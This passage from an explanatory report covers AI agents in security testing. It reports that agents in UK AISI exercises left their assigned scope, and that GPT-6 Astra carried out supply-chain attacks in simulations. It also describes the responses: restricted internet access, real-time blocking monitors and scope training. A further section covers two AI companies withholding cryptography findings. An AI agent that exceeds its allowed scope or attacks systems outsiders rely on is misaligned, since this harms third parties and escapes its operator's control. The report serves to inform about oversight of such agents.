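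AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic, stopped all the tests within an hour, and found no resulting harm in the outside world. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions implied that the task was impossible without leaving its scope. That cannot be the whole explanation, because agents also left the scope in runs where they had everything they needed.

AISI had not specifically told the agents to leave outsiders alone. A human tester would not have needed telling, because training, contracts and the fear of arrest cover what a client's instructions leave out. An agent's operator has to write those limits down and enforce them. AISI is now restricting internet access in these exercises and adding monitors that can block an action as it happens. In later simulations that touched no real systems, GPT-6 Astra still carried out attacks of this kind, on software that other people rely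 on, in 29.2% of cases (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*).

While developing GPT-6 Cyber, a model for approved testing teams, OpenAI used a simulation based on the Hugging Face break-in to try to teach the model to stay within the systems it may touch. Good results in a simulation may not carry over to a real client's network, so a testing firm still needs technical barriers around its agents. The firm and its staff could lose the contract and their reputation, so they at least have a reason to build those barriers.

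### Findings kept back

AI companies can also find weaknesses before anyone outside does. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They said there was no immediate threat to the public. The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

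This resembles coordinated disclosure, but the weaknesses are in the mathematics, so no single maker can issue a fix. Users of the affected cryptography have to replace it with newer standards based on different mathematics, which can take years. The companies argue that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making the same discoveries, so secrecy can only gain time. They plan to finish replacing the cryptography in their own systems in the first half of 2027.
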